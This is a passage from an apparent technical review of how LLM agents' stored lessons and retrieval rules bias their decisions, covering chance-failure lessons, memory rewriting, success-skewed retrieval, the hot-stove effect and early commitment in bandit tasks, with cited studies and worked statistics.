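
The study tested two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second replaced the separate success and failure instructions with one neutral instruction that invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows the share of next runs in which models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

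| Endpoint | Original instruction | With decision note | Single neutral instruction | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
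| All eleven endpoints | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but not for every model. The decision note clearly reduced the harm for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but not for Qwen, Mistral or Kimi. The neutral instruction helped all six models except Mistral, which did about equally badly under all three instructions. Because the neutral version changed two things at once, the study can't show whether the improvement came from the common wording or from the option to change nothing.

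Every failure in the experiment was harmless noise, so the results favor any instruction that makes a model less ready to react. When a tool has really broken, the agent should switch, and a model told it can say that nothing needs to change might not record the fault. Anyone who adopts either version should also test it on real breakdowns.

### Why bad luck did more harm than good luck

In this experiment, lessons from unlucky failures did far more harm than lessons from lucky successes, which were almost harmless, even though successes might seem more dangerous because they make an agent overconfident. Selection did not cause the harm, because the models wrote lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures to an experience store is the obvious way to correct success bias, but if the agent records them as advice rather than as counted outcomes, it may turn against its best option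 and, through the hot-stove effect, never return to it.

*Lessons from Luck* offers possible reasons for the asymmetry, all untested. The instruction used after failures implies that something about the run needs fixing, while after a lucky success the log itself contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripted runs also differed in more than tool quality, because the agent cited the tool's reliability when it chose the better one but gave no reason when it chose the worse one.

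The immediate harm is small. Suppose an agent usually uses the tool that succeeds 84 percent of the time and writes a lesson after every run. It will see 16 chance failures in 100 runs. At the average effect of 11.2 points, those failures lead to about two extra uses of the tool that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and less than one extra failed run. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the same calculation gives five or six extra uses and slightly more than one extra failed run. The harm would be greater if a single failure did serious damage, or if the agent abandoned the better tool for good.

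The finding about lucky successes may not apply to agents without a complete log. Every model in the study had access to hundreds of past results for both tools, and those results contradicted any lesson in favor of the worse one. Many working agents have only their lessons and a few retrieved runs. A tool that works 60 percent of the time will succeed on most first tries, and an agent whose only record is that first success has no reason to look for another tool. If the agent stores only successes, later failures won't correct that impression. Lacking a complete log could also make lessons from chance failures more harmful, since the agent couldn't check them against the tool's good record. The study didn't test either case.

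### Whether agents use their lessons at all

A bad lesson does harm only if the agent acts on it, and agents often seem not to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested four memory systems with 13 language models in nine environments. They replaced or damaged the stored experience and checked whether the agent's success rate changed. If an agent does just as well with nonsense in place of its lessons, it can't have been relying on their content.

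Agents depended heavily on full records of past runs and much less on condensed lessons. In one test, a team of agents built on the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded at 78.4 percent of simulated household tasks. The success rate fell to 47.8 percent when the researchers replaced the team's records with records of unrelated tasks, but only to 77.6 percent when they replaced its lessons with strings of symbols. This fits the evidence that agents copy the past runs they retrieve, a pattern called experience-following.

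To check whether the full records had drawn attention away from the lessons, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them, or replacing them with generic statements unrelated to the task, made little difference and sometimes improved the result slightly. Some of the benefit may come from having a block of advice in the prompt, whatever its content.

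That seems to conflict with *Lessons from Luck*, where two lessons in the same format, one written from a failure and one from a success, led to very different choices. Those lessons addressed exactly the choice the model had to make next. Many of the lessons Zhao and colleagues examined were vague, and the models often knew enough to answer knowledge questions without them. An average success rate can also stay the same when a lesson helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

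Lessons did sometimes hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. The lessons had led it to stray from the user's request, rely on assumptions that didn't fit the page, or jump to a conclusion. In one case, a user asked for chargers made by Anker. The agent saw no matching products, followed a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers in the results. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter to run the search and listed the chargers with their prices. As with the regressions that Lee and colleagues counted, some of these failures would probably have happened anyway.

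### Damage from rewriting

Lessons can also go wrong with no bad luck, no missing failures and no mistaken grades. Many systems don't leave a lesson as first written. After each new task, a model reads the existing lessons and revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round of updates, it could solve only about ten of the same 19 puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the share it failed, but the body of the paper shows that this was roughly the share it still solved.)

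Picking puzzles that a model has already solved can create its own selection effect, because some of those successes may have been lucky and the model would miss a few on a second try. That is an unlikely explanation here, because in a control where GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it continued to solve every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

The researchers also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the updates and 38.5 percent after ten. That 20-point drop is a better measure of the damage than the collapse on the 19 puzzles.

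To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same material in the same order and changed only what it could see or do during an update.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
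| Write no lessons and keep the full records | 76.6% |

The paper describes rewriting lessons in place as the most damaging step, but in these figures, banning rewriting alone recovered about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones recovered another 20. A model that sees an earlier mistake while writing a new lesson tends to build on it. Deleting lessons helped. Even the best way of writing them did worse than keeping the full records.

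Zhang's web page about the same work, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how one lesson lost a key detail. The task was to recolor the largest object in a grid. After the first round, the lesson was to look for "max size". After 50 rounds, it referred only to the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute". The later version no longer specifies which attribute matters, though it sounds more general. Each revision starts from the previous text rather than from the original run, so a lost detail is unlikely to return.

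Stronger models have the same problem, but later. Zhang and colleagues tested four recent models as coding agents that managed their own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and had fallen to 68 after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28 percent to 40 and then to 18, while GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 percent to 58 and fell back to 48, still above its score without memory.

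## When the search through memory returns mostly successes

An agent that stores a record of every run and its true outcome can still misjudge its success rate, because it reads only a few of those records before it acts. Most of the agents described so far retrieve fewer than ten at a time, so the rule for which records to retrieve matters as much as the rule for which to store.

### Three ways to rank records

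Most systems search by similarity. An encoder, which is a small model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The search compares the new task's list with each stored task's list and returns the closest matches. This comparison doesn't use outcomes, so if the store holds every similar task and 60 percent of them succeeded, about 60 percent of the retrieved records will be successes on average, although any one set of five can differ a lot.

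Some systems also rank records by past usefulness. If usefulness is measured by how well the record's own run went, the ranking favors successes by design. Asadolahi and colleagues analyze a version in which the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its stored score and a smaller *T* gives the score more weight. If successes score 1 and failures score 0, the selection ratio is *e*^(1/*T*), meaning a success is that many times as likely to be retrieved as a failure. At *T* = 0.5 the ratio is about 7.4, so a true success rate of 60 percent would appear as about 92 percent among the retrieved records.

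False grades weaken this ranking. Suppose the store holds equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a score of 0, wrong answers make up 12 percent of what the search returns at *T* = 0.5. If the agent has mistakenly given them 0.8, they make up 40 percent. That is still better than the 50 percent a similarity search would return, but all the records now look like successes. Inflated scores don't change which records a similarity search returns, but an agent that sees a high score next to a wrong answer may trust it more.

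A record's usefulness can also mean how well later tasks went when the agent had it in view. By this measure, a warning from a failed run can rank high if tasks tend to go well when the agent sees it.

Ranking by recency ignores outcomes, so the last 50 records show the agent's recent success rate. That rate is often more relevant than the overall rate if the agent or its surroundings have changed. The ranking is misleading if failures take longer than successes to reach the store, as they can in logs of closed trades. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* gives old results less weight when estimating which form of advice works best, but ignores age when choosing past runs to show as examples. An old run can still be a good example when its result is no longer good evidence about the present.

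### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) worked out in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* what happens in the long run to a learner who remembers some results more readily than others. In each period the learner observes a situation, picks an action and sees the result. A memory function gives the probability that the learner recalls each past experience, and this probability may depend on the situation, the action and the result. The learner treats the recalled experiences as the only ones that happened and picks the action that looks best based on them.

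Those choices determine what the learner can remember next. In a selective-memory equilibrium, the learner behaves in the way that seems best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit what it remembers of the results of that behavior. The economists prove that if the learner's behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

In their simplest example, the learner always recalls successes and recalls each failure with probability *f*. If the true success rate is *p*, the learner comes to believe in a rate of

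*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time and recalls every success but only 80 percent of its failures. Each success is then 1.25 times as likely to be recalled as each failure (a selection ratio of 1.25), and the agent will believe that its success rate is 5/9, or about 56 percent.

Suppose the agent that looks after nightly data jobs has this memory. Patching a script works 50 percent of the time, and the agent knows that rerunning the job works 53 percent of the time. After 100 patches, it recalls all 50 successes but only 40 of the 50 failures, so it concludes that patching works 56 percent of the time and keeps patching. More patches only make it more confident. An agent with a complete memory would have switched to rerunning.

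The error can also distort beliefs about other things. In another of the economists' examples, the learner shares a project with a coworker, and each is right half the time. The learner overestimates its own ability at 56 percent, so it blames the coworker for the projects that fail. If they split the work equally, it puts the coworker's ability at 44 percent. It then delegates less. Once it does 80 percent of the work itself, it attributes the whole shortfall to the coworker's small share, and its estimate of the coworker's ability drops to 28 percent. An agent that can either do a task or hand it to another agent could fall into the same pattern.

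The result is the same whether the learner permanently loses an experience when it happens or recalls a different subset each time. In an agent, the first case corresponds to a skewed store and the second to a skewed search. Knowing that its memory is incomplete does not help the learner if it assumes that it forgets at random. Telling an agent in its prompt that the store is incomplete would therefore do little unless the agent were also told which results tend to be missing.

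In this greatly simplified model, the learner recalls more and more experiences over time and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. A language model does neither reliably, and an agent's estimate from five records will also fluctuate by chance.

### Investors who forgot their losses

People misremember investment results in this direction. In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025) had 229 people, mostly business and economics students, choose between a safe bond and a stock. The stock was equally likely to be a good one, which gained in 60 percent of periods on average, or a bad one, which gained in 40 percent. Everyone then watched 12 results from the stock. Without warning, some had to recall them immediately and others a week later.

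After a week, those who had bought the stock recalled, on average, 0.9 more gains and 0.7 fewer losses than they had seen. When the error is calculated as a percentage for each person and then averaged, they recalled 23 percent more gains and 10 percent fewer losses. Someone who saw six of each and made the average error in number would recall 6.9 gains and 5.3 losses, equivalent to a selection ratio of about 1.3. Those who answered immediately made errors less than half as large.

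The distorted memories were accompanied by worse decisions. After a week, people overestimated the chance that they held the good stock by 8 percentage points. When they could invest again, 41.9 percent of the stock buyers in the delayed group chose the stock even though the bond had the higher expected return, compared with 20.5 percent in the immediate group.

A further experiment with 487 people tested whether showing them the full record of their results would help. A week after watching those results, they could bet up to 100 points that they had picked the better of two stocks. Among those who had picked the worse one, people relying on memory bet 46.3 points on average, and people with the full record on the screen bet 31.5, about a third less.

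Gödker and colleagues think people suppress losses to protect their self-image. In an experiment with 498 people, the delayed-recall group's error was no longer statistically significant when accurate recall paid 50 dollars or pounds instead of 8, or when the researchers assigned the stock instead of letting people choose it. The result for assigned stocks is weaker evidence than the loss of significance suggests, because the difference between delayed and immediate recall was almost the same as with chosen stocks. A search program has no self-image to protect, but for agents, as for people, a skewed set of remembered results affects the next decision, and seeing the whole record helps.

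### Five wins out of five

A developer who builds a memory tool for trading agents has published a case that seems to show the same effect. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 made 2,000 decisions about whether to trade, using past gold prices. Without memory it made six trades, won five and gained $176 on a balance of $10,000. With memory it made seven, won four and lost $28. Two of its three losses, costing $437 together, came from a momentum strategy that it had never used without memory. The developer found that before those trades, the search had given the agent five similar past trades, all of them wins.

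That sounds damning, but it could easily be chance. By the second of the momentum trades, the store held 12 records, nine of them wins. Five records drawn at random from those 12 would all be wins with probability

9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 0.16

A search with no preference for wins would return such a set about one time in six. The difference in results is no stronger as evidence, because if memory had no effect and the 13 trades were shuffled between the two runs, the run without memory would get at least five of the nine wins about a third of the time.

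The developer then required at least one of the five retrieved trades to be a loss and repeated 200 decisions. This time the agent made one trade, which won. It had previously made two and lost money. But the new search supplied past trades at all 200 decisions and the old one at only 41, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a loss. The case proves little, because there were so few trades and the report's author builds the tool it recommends, but it is useful as a clear example of what an agent can end up reading.

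### Whether similarity search is skewed by nature

The developer also claims that any similarity search will return too many wins, even from a balanced store. The developer reasons that traders design strategies for ordinary market conditions, so wins cluster there, while losses are scattered among unusual conditions. Most searches happen in ordinary conditions, so they find mostly wins.

A similarity search can return a higher share of successes than the agent's overall record without misleading the agent. Suppose an agent has made 100 trades on ordinary days and won 80, and 100 on unusual days and won 40. Its overall success rate is 60 percent. On an ordinary day, the search will return about 80 percent wins. That is above the overall rate, but it is the right rate for deciding whether to trade that day. On an unusual day, the same search will return about 40 percent wins.

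Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the chance of recalling an experience depends only on how similar its situation is to the present one, and not on the action or the result, the learner ends up with correct beliefs about the actions it takes. It may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take, and similarity can affect how fast it learns. The proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers from the start. It doesn't cover the mistake of an agent that reads 80 percent wins on an ordinary day and takes that as its rate for all days.

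Similarity search misleads when the store is already skewed. If the agent had failed to record half of its losses on ordinary days, the search would return 80 wins for every 10 losses, or 89 percent wins. It also misleads if the system factors outcomes into the ranking, or if the records are worded like the present case but differ in what determines success.

Failures are not always far from the query either. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini in simulated household tasks. In one condition, artificial distractors made up 75 percent of the records. The table shows the share of the five retrieved records that were relevant.

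| Rule for keeping records | Normal memory | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Keep the latest 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Delete the lowest-scoring records when full | 16.9% | 16.6% |

The store that kept everything returned the closest matches, with an average similarity of 0.87, because many of the failed distractors were similar to the query. A pure similarity search therefore favored failures here. The distractors were planted, so the test shows only that this can happen. Keeping the latest records did not help, because most of them were distractors.

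The rule that still worked well with distractors present scores each record on features such as success, age, how often the agent has used it and whether it duplicates another. The agent using this rule completed 97 of 100 tasks under those conditions. Without distractors, the rules that limited the store's size differed by amounts small enough to be chance. Because success counts in the score, though, this rule can also delete failures first. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the memory comes from the agent's own runs, so its quality also depends on how the agent behaves.

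### Drawing successes and failures separately

A search can draw separately from successes and failures so that the agent sees both, a method statisticians call stratified sampling. Rada and Lisý (2026) used it in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* for an agent that plays tic-tac-toe. Before each move, the agent retrieves eight similar past moves, about half from games with a positive reward and half from the rest. If one group runs short, the search fills the gap from the other. Rada and Lisý worried that searching by similarity alone might return only one kind of outcome, and their example is a set with only losses.

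The agent ran on GPT-5 nano and played an opponent that never makes a mistake, so a draw was the best possible result. A direct adaptation of an earlier memory system drew none of its games, mostly because it produced invalid moves or replies the program couldn't read. A rebuilt version with stratified retrieval drew 81.8 percent. Adding a review of every move after each game, and general rules written from those reviews, raised the draw rate to 86.8 percent.

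These numbers don't show how much the stratified search contributed, because Rada and Lisý introduced it alongside stricter message formats and the removal of duplicate records, and never tested it alone. Fewer invalid moves could account for much of the jump from zero. The agent's opponent also played perfectly, so the agent had draws and losses to learn from but no wins.

Reviewing each move separately allows a sound move from a lost game to serve as an example to follow. Drawing equal numbers of successes and failures still relies on the final result, so the sample can contain unequal numbers of good and bad moves.

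*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps two collections. One holds skills, which describe what to do and when, and the other holds recurring mistakes with their likely causes and remedies. Before each task, the agent receives the top entries from both. On the two hardest levels of a physics puzzle benchmark, where models without this system almost always failed, the agent solved 83 and 96 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 and 76 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The system also lets the agent run experiments and improve its skills over several rounds, so the separate collections are only one possible reason for the gains.

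Each skill has a score based on the rewards of the runs that demonstrated or used it. One skill for a catapult puzzle scores 0.93 and draws on four puzzle configurations. These scores are a reasonable way to choose advice, but an agent that read 0.93 as its chance of solving the next catapult puzzle would be judging from a few selected runs.

### Giving neglected records a turn

Ranking by past usefulness can also produce a hot-stove effect, in which a good lesson loses its place in the search after a task fails for some other reason. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, counter this with an exploration bonus, an addition to the score that is largest for records the agent has rarely used:

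retrieval score = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × (usefulness + √(ln *N* / *n*))

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved this lesson (or 1 if it never has); *N* is the total number of retrievals; and *α* sets the weight on similarity. Usefulness starts at 0.5 and moves toward 1 when a task succeeds with the lesson in context, or toward 0 when the task fails. After 1,000 total retrievals, a lesson retrieved once gets a bonus of 2.6 and one retrieved 25 times gets 0.5. Since usefulness can't exceed 1, a lesson that has hardly been tried will usually outrank an equally similar one that has been retrieved often.

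The researchers compared search rules on WebShop, a simulated online store, using the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Unlike most agents discussed here, their agent also learned through changes to the model's parameters. It was shown lessons in half of its practice attempts. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Search rule | Tasks completed | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
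| No memory | 74.7% | 2.7 |
| Similarity | 70.1% | 5.5 |
| Similarity and usefulness | 69.5% | 8.7 |
| Similarity, usefulness and bonus | 78.6% | 1.6 |

Memory helped only when the agent used the bonus. Similarity search kept returning a small group of lessons, many of them more than 15 times, while the agent with the bonus retrieved most lessons about five times. The bonus's nine-point advantage over the same rule without it is uncertain, though, because there were only three runs and the results without the bonus varied widely. Similarity search isn't always harmful, since it raised the success rate from 66.9 to 75.3 percent when the researchers used a different method of crediting actions during training.

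*More Memory, Worse Agents* applies a similar bonus when its system chooses between showing past runs directly and turning them into temporary advice. The bonus favors whichever option the agent has tried least on similar tasks. The system's overall results don't separate the bonus's effect from that of the rest of the design.

An exploration bonus spreads retrieval more evenly over the store. It can bring back a lesson that did poorly early on by chance, but it doesn't make the retrieved records a fair sample of outcomes. The agent could still read five successes in a row, or five lessons whose outcomes it never sees.

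### What a quota hides

Forcing failures into the retrieved set guards against the agent seeing five successes out of five, but it also stops it from working out how often an action succeeds. The table shows the average share of successes an agent would see if its store were large and complete and all the records were equally similar to the present task.

| True success rate | Five records at random | Five, with at least one failure | Eight, half from each group |
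|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

With a half-and-half quota, an action that nearly always works looks the same as one that nearly always fails. The quota cancels each action's true odds by favoring its rarer outcome. If an action works 95 percent of the time, a stored failure is 19 times as likely as a stored success to reach the agent, while for an action that works 10 percent of the time, a stored success is nine times as likely as a stored failure to do so. Requiring only one failure in five distorts the records less, but it still makes the most reliable actions look worse than they are, and an agent that took the records at face value might avoid them.

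Removing duplicates hides the rate in a similar way. The tic-tac-toe agent stores each combination of position, move and reward only once, so that a common result can't crowd out a rare one. If a move from one position led to 19 losses and one draw, the store holds one loss and one draw.

A quota is still useful for choosing examples, since an agent that has seen how a patch works and how it fails is better prepared to write one. The success rate then has to come from another source, such as a count of outcomes over all the similar records, including those not retrieved. The system can add the count in a line such as "patching worked in 144 of 240 recorded attempts on this kind of fault." In the experiment on investors' memory, showing the full record on the screen served much the same purpose. The count still reflects any skew in the stored records, but not the additional skew from the search.

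*More Memory, Worse Agents* uses separate searches for the two jobs. The first goes through a log of results on similar tasks, both successes and failures, and estimates how well each way of using past runs has worked. The second picks the runs themselves, taking successes for imitation and plans and mainly failures for warnings. Because the rates come from the first search, selecting runs by outcome in the second can't distort them. The rates only guide the choice of advice, so an agent deciding whether to patch a script would also need a count of successes and failures for patching itself.

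## Options dropped after early bad luck

An agent that logs every outcome correctly can still underrate some of its options, because its choices determine how many results each option gets. The agent keeps using an option that does well at first, so new results correct any overestimate, but it stops using one that does badly, so an underestimate goes uncorrected. Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

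The hot-stove effect makes options look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in a store that loses records of failures. The effect can arise from a lesson written after one failure, or even from a plain average of the results.

### Why 48 percent and 60 percent are both right

Suppose 100 agents each have an option that works 60 percent of the time. Each agent tries it once, and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeds. On average, the results are as follows.

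| Results | Agents | Trials | Successes | Each agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Success, then failure | 24 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| Success, then success | 36 | 72 | 72 | 100% |
| All agents | 100 | 160 | 96 | 48% on average |

The agents' estimates average 48 percent, although 96 of the 160 trials, or 60 percent, succeeded. Each trial has a 60 percent chance of success whatever came before it, so no single trial is biased. The average of the estimates is lower because it counts each agent equally, and the 40 agents who began with a failure make up 40 percent of the agents but supply only 25 percent of the trials.

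Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the gap:

bias of the average = −(covariance of the average and the number of trials) / (expected number of trials)

Here agents with better averages also have more trials. The covariance between the two is 0.192 and the expected number of trials is 1.6, so the bias is −0.192/1.6 = −0.12, which is the 12-point difference between 60 and 48 percent.

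Someone who runs many separate agents can therefore avoid the bias by pooling their trials instead of averaging their estimates. This works only if each agent decides from its own results. If all 100 shared one experience store and followed the same rule, a failure by the first agent would stop the other 99 from trying the option, and the pooled record would be a single failure.

### Using an option less is enough

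The bias can appear even if an agent never abandons an option but tries it less after early bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of such learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because, on average, ten more results bring an early average of +1 down to about 0.17, while one more result raises an early average of −1 only to about −0.67.

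If the standard deviation is five times as large, the bias is too. Options with variable results are therefore underrated the most, and Denrell and March also found a bias against new options. Survivorship, by contrast, makes risky methods look better than they are.

A learner could try to compensate by giving small samples less weight. Denrell shows that if learners do this by the rules of probability, their beliefs are correct on average over all the options they might face. But when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most learners' estimates still end up below that average, and a minority of high estimates makes up the difference.

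An agent that gives a new method more trials before dropping it is less likely to lose a good method, but it also spends longer on bad ones. Suppose an agent's current method works half the time and a new one works 60 percent of the time. If the agent drops the new method whenever the first trial fails, it will lose the better method 40 percent of the time. If it waits for 20 trials and drops the new method only if fewer than half succeed, that falls to 13 percent. But the agent will also give 20 trials to a new method that works only 40 percent of the time, which leads to two more failures on average than the current method would. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower learning and less reliable recall make a learner more willing to try risky and new things but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

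### Correcting the average

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that this bias arises under two conditions. The first is that, other things being equal, a better record never makes the agent less likely to choose an option. The second is that when the agent passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, every option's observed average is, in expectation, below its true average, unless the option's results have no effect on how often the agent uses it. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

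Suppose the agent that looks after nightly data jobs can patch a script, which works with probability *p*, or rerun the job, which works with probability *r*. It tries each once and gives the third trial to whichever did better, choosing the patch if they tie. For this case, Nie and colleagues derive

bias for patching = −½ *p*(1 − *p*)*r*

bias for rerunning = −½ *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

If patching works 60 percent of the time and rerunning works 70 percent, the agent's average success rates for them will be 51.6 and 65.8 percent in expectation, both too low.

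The bias shrinks for options the agent keeps using, but it can last if the agent always picks the option with the best average so far. In simulations of that rule, with payoffs that had a standard deviation of 1, the averages were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 trials.

One correction is to use the chosen option twice each time. The agent bases its future choices on the first result and its estimate on the second, which it ignores when choosing. The estimate is then unbiased, but it uses only half the data. (The second trial is a small case of deliberate retesting, which an agent's owner can also build into how the agent collects its records.)

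Nie and colleagues propose a second method, conditional maximum likelihood, which finds the true values that best explain the recorded results, given the choices those results led the agent to make. In their tests with 8 to 40 trials, this removed 82 to 98 percent of the bias.

They also compared the methods by mean squared error, which combines bias with random error. The test used five options and 40 trials, with a rule that usually picked the option with the best average and sometimes chose at random. The new method's error was 62 percent of the plain average's, while holding out half the data raised it to 135 percent. Inverse probability weighting raised it to 290 percent, because a few results with large weights can dominate the estimate.

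Neither holding out data nor conditional maximum likelihood can correct the bias in an ordinary log afterwards. The first requires extra trials, and the second requires random noise in the agent's choices and an exact description of how it made them. When a language model chooses by reasoning in words, its owner rarely has one.

### When the bias turns upward

The theorem by Nie and colleagues concerns an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. People more often look at the option that did best, when the results look good, so Shin and colleagues consider the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners. They show that favoring good options during the trials biases the averages down, but stopping on a good run or picking the best option afterwards biases them up.

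The stopping rule has a large effect on estimates from short runs of trials. If an agent tests an option that works 60 percent of the time and stops at the first success, its estimate of the success rate will average 77 percent. If it stops at the first failure, the estimate will average 39 percent. In both cases, the pooled trials of many such agents would still give 60 percent.

Picking the strategy with the best record overstates its success rate even if the agent never adapts its choices during the trials. Suppose an agent tries ten strategies 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of 60 percent. The best record will show a 76 percent success rate on average, and about three times in four it will include at least 15 successes. An engineer who sees only that record will expect the strategy to succeed about 76 percent of the time, although its true rate is 60 percent.

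The error grows with the number of strategies and shrinks with the number of trials. The best of a hundred equal strategies would show about 86 percent after 20 trials each, and the best of ten would show about 65 percent after 200 trials each. Fresh trials of the winner give an unbiased estimate if the engineer sets the number of trials in advance and leaves out the results that made it the winner.

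When an agent favors good options, stops early and reports the winner, the direction of the overall bias isn't obvious. Shin and colleagues determined the direction for one widely used algorithm, which stops once the number of trials of one option reaches a set multiple of all the other options' trials combined. The average it reports for that option is always too high in expectation. The averages of options it stopped trying early may still be too low.

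### Early commitment in language models

Researchers study this behavior with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a task in which they chose between two planets to look for gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices. The models saw their past results and had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

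When both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, the models still usually settled on one. At the least random setting, one planet received at least 80 of the 100 choices in 97 percent of DeepSeek's runs, 95 percent of Gemini's and 90 percent of GPT-4.1's. Nearly all runs began with planet X. But at another setting, DeepSeek chose the two planets equally often across all runs, so in many of them it must have switched to Y early and stayed there.

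That did no harm when the planets were equally good. In a second task, X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent, and at the least random setting the models chose X in 95 to 98 percent of trials. But they tended to try X first, so the task hardly tested whether they could recover from a bad start. Making the output more random didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after half of its losses, and its average reward fell from 74 to 50.

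*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. A model had to delegate each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might need more. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs of 50 questions. All three tended to send nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled too early.

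The researchers then tested Qwen on a simpler version, in which one peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Without help, Qwen mostly used the worse peer in the last ten rounds of 50 percent of runs, no better than chance. When the researchers gave it a formula that adds an exploration bonus to each peer's success rate, that share fell to 23 percent. When a calculator also worked out the scores, the share fell to zero. This small model could follow a good exploration rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic.

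*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar gap in models that reason before they act. The models expressed an intention to explore in 92 percent of their reasoning traces, but that intention did not correlate with how new or rare their chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

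Training can raise a model's rewards while making it more likely to abandon the best option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on bandits with five options. Before training, the model earned 0.79 per trial over 300 trials and never permanently abandoned the best option. A version trained to imitate a standard exploration algorithm earned 1.05, but in five of 64 runs (7.8 percent) it never chose the best option again after trial 50. The exact rate is uncertain because so few runs were affected.

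The trained model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The standard algorithm uses a bonus like RetroAgent's, proportional to √(ln *N* / *n*). *N* counts all trials and *n* counts only trials of that option, so the bonus slowly grows while the option goes unused, and the algorithm eventually tries it again. The model had replaced *N* with *n* + 1, so the bonus stayed the same however long the option went unused.

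An option's name can affect whether it gets a fair trial. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative labels made models explore less, which improved results when the labels matched the payoffs but made results much worse when they didn't. A useful tool with an unpromising name may therefore get few trials or none.

Models also commit early when they search a range of options for the best one. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), models looking for the highest point of a hidden curve often found a small peak and spent most of their remaining attempts near it. Simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found did better than the models on every task in the study.

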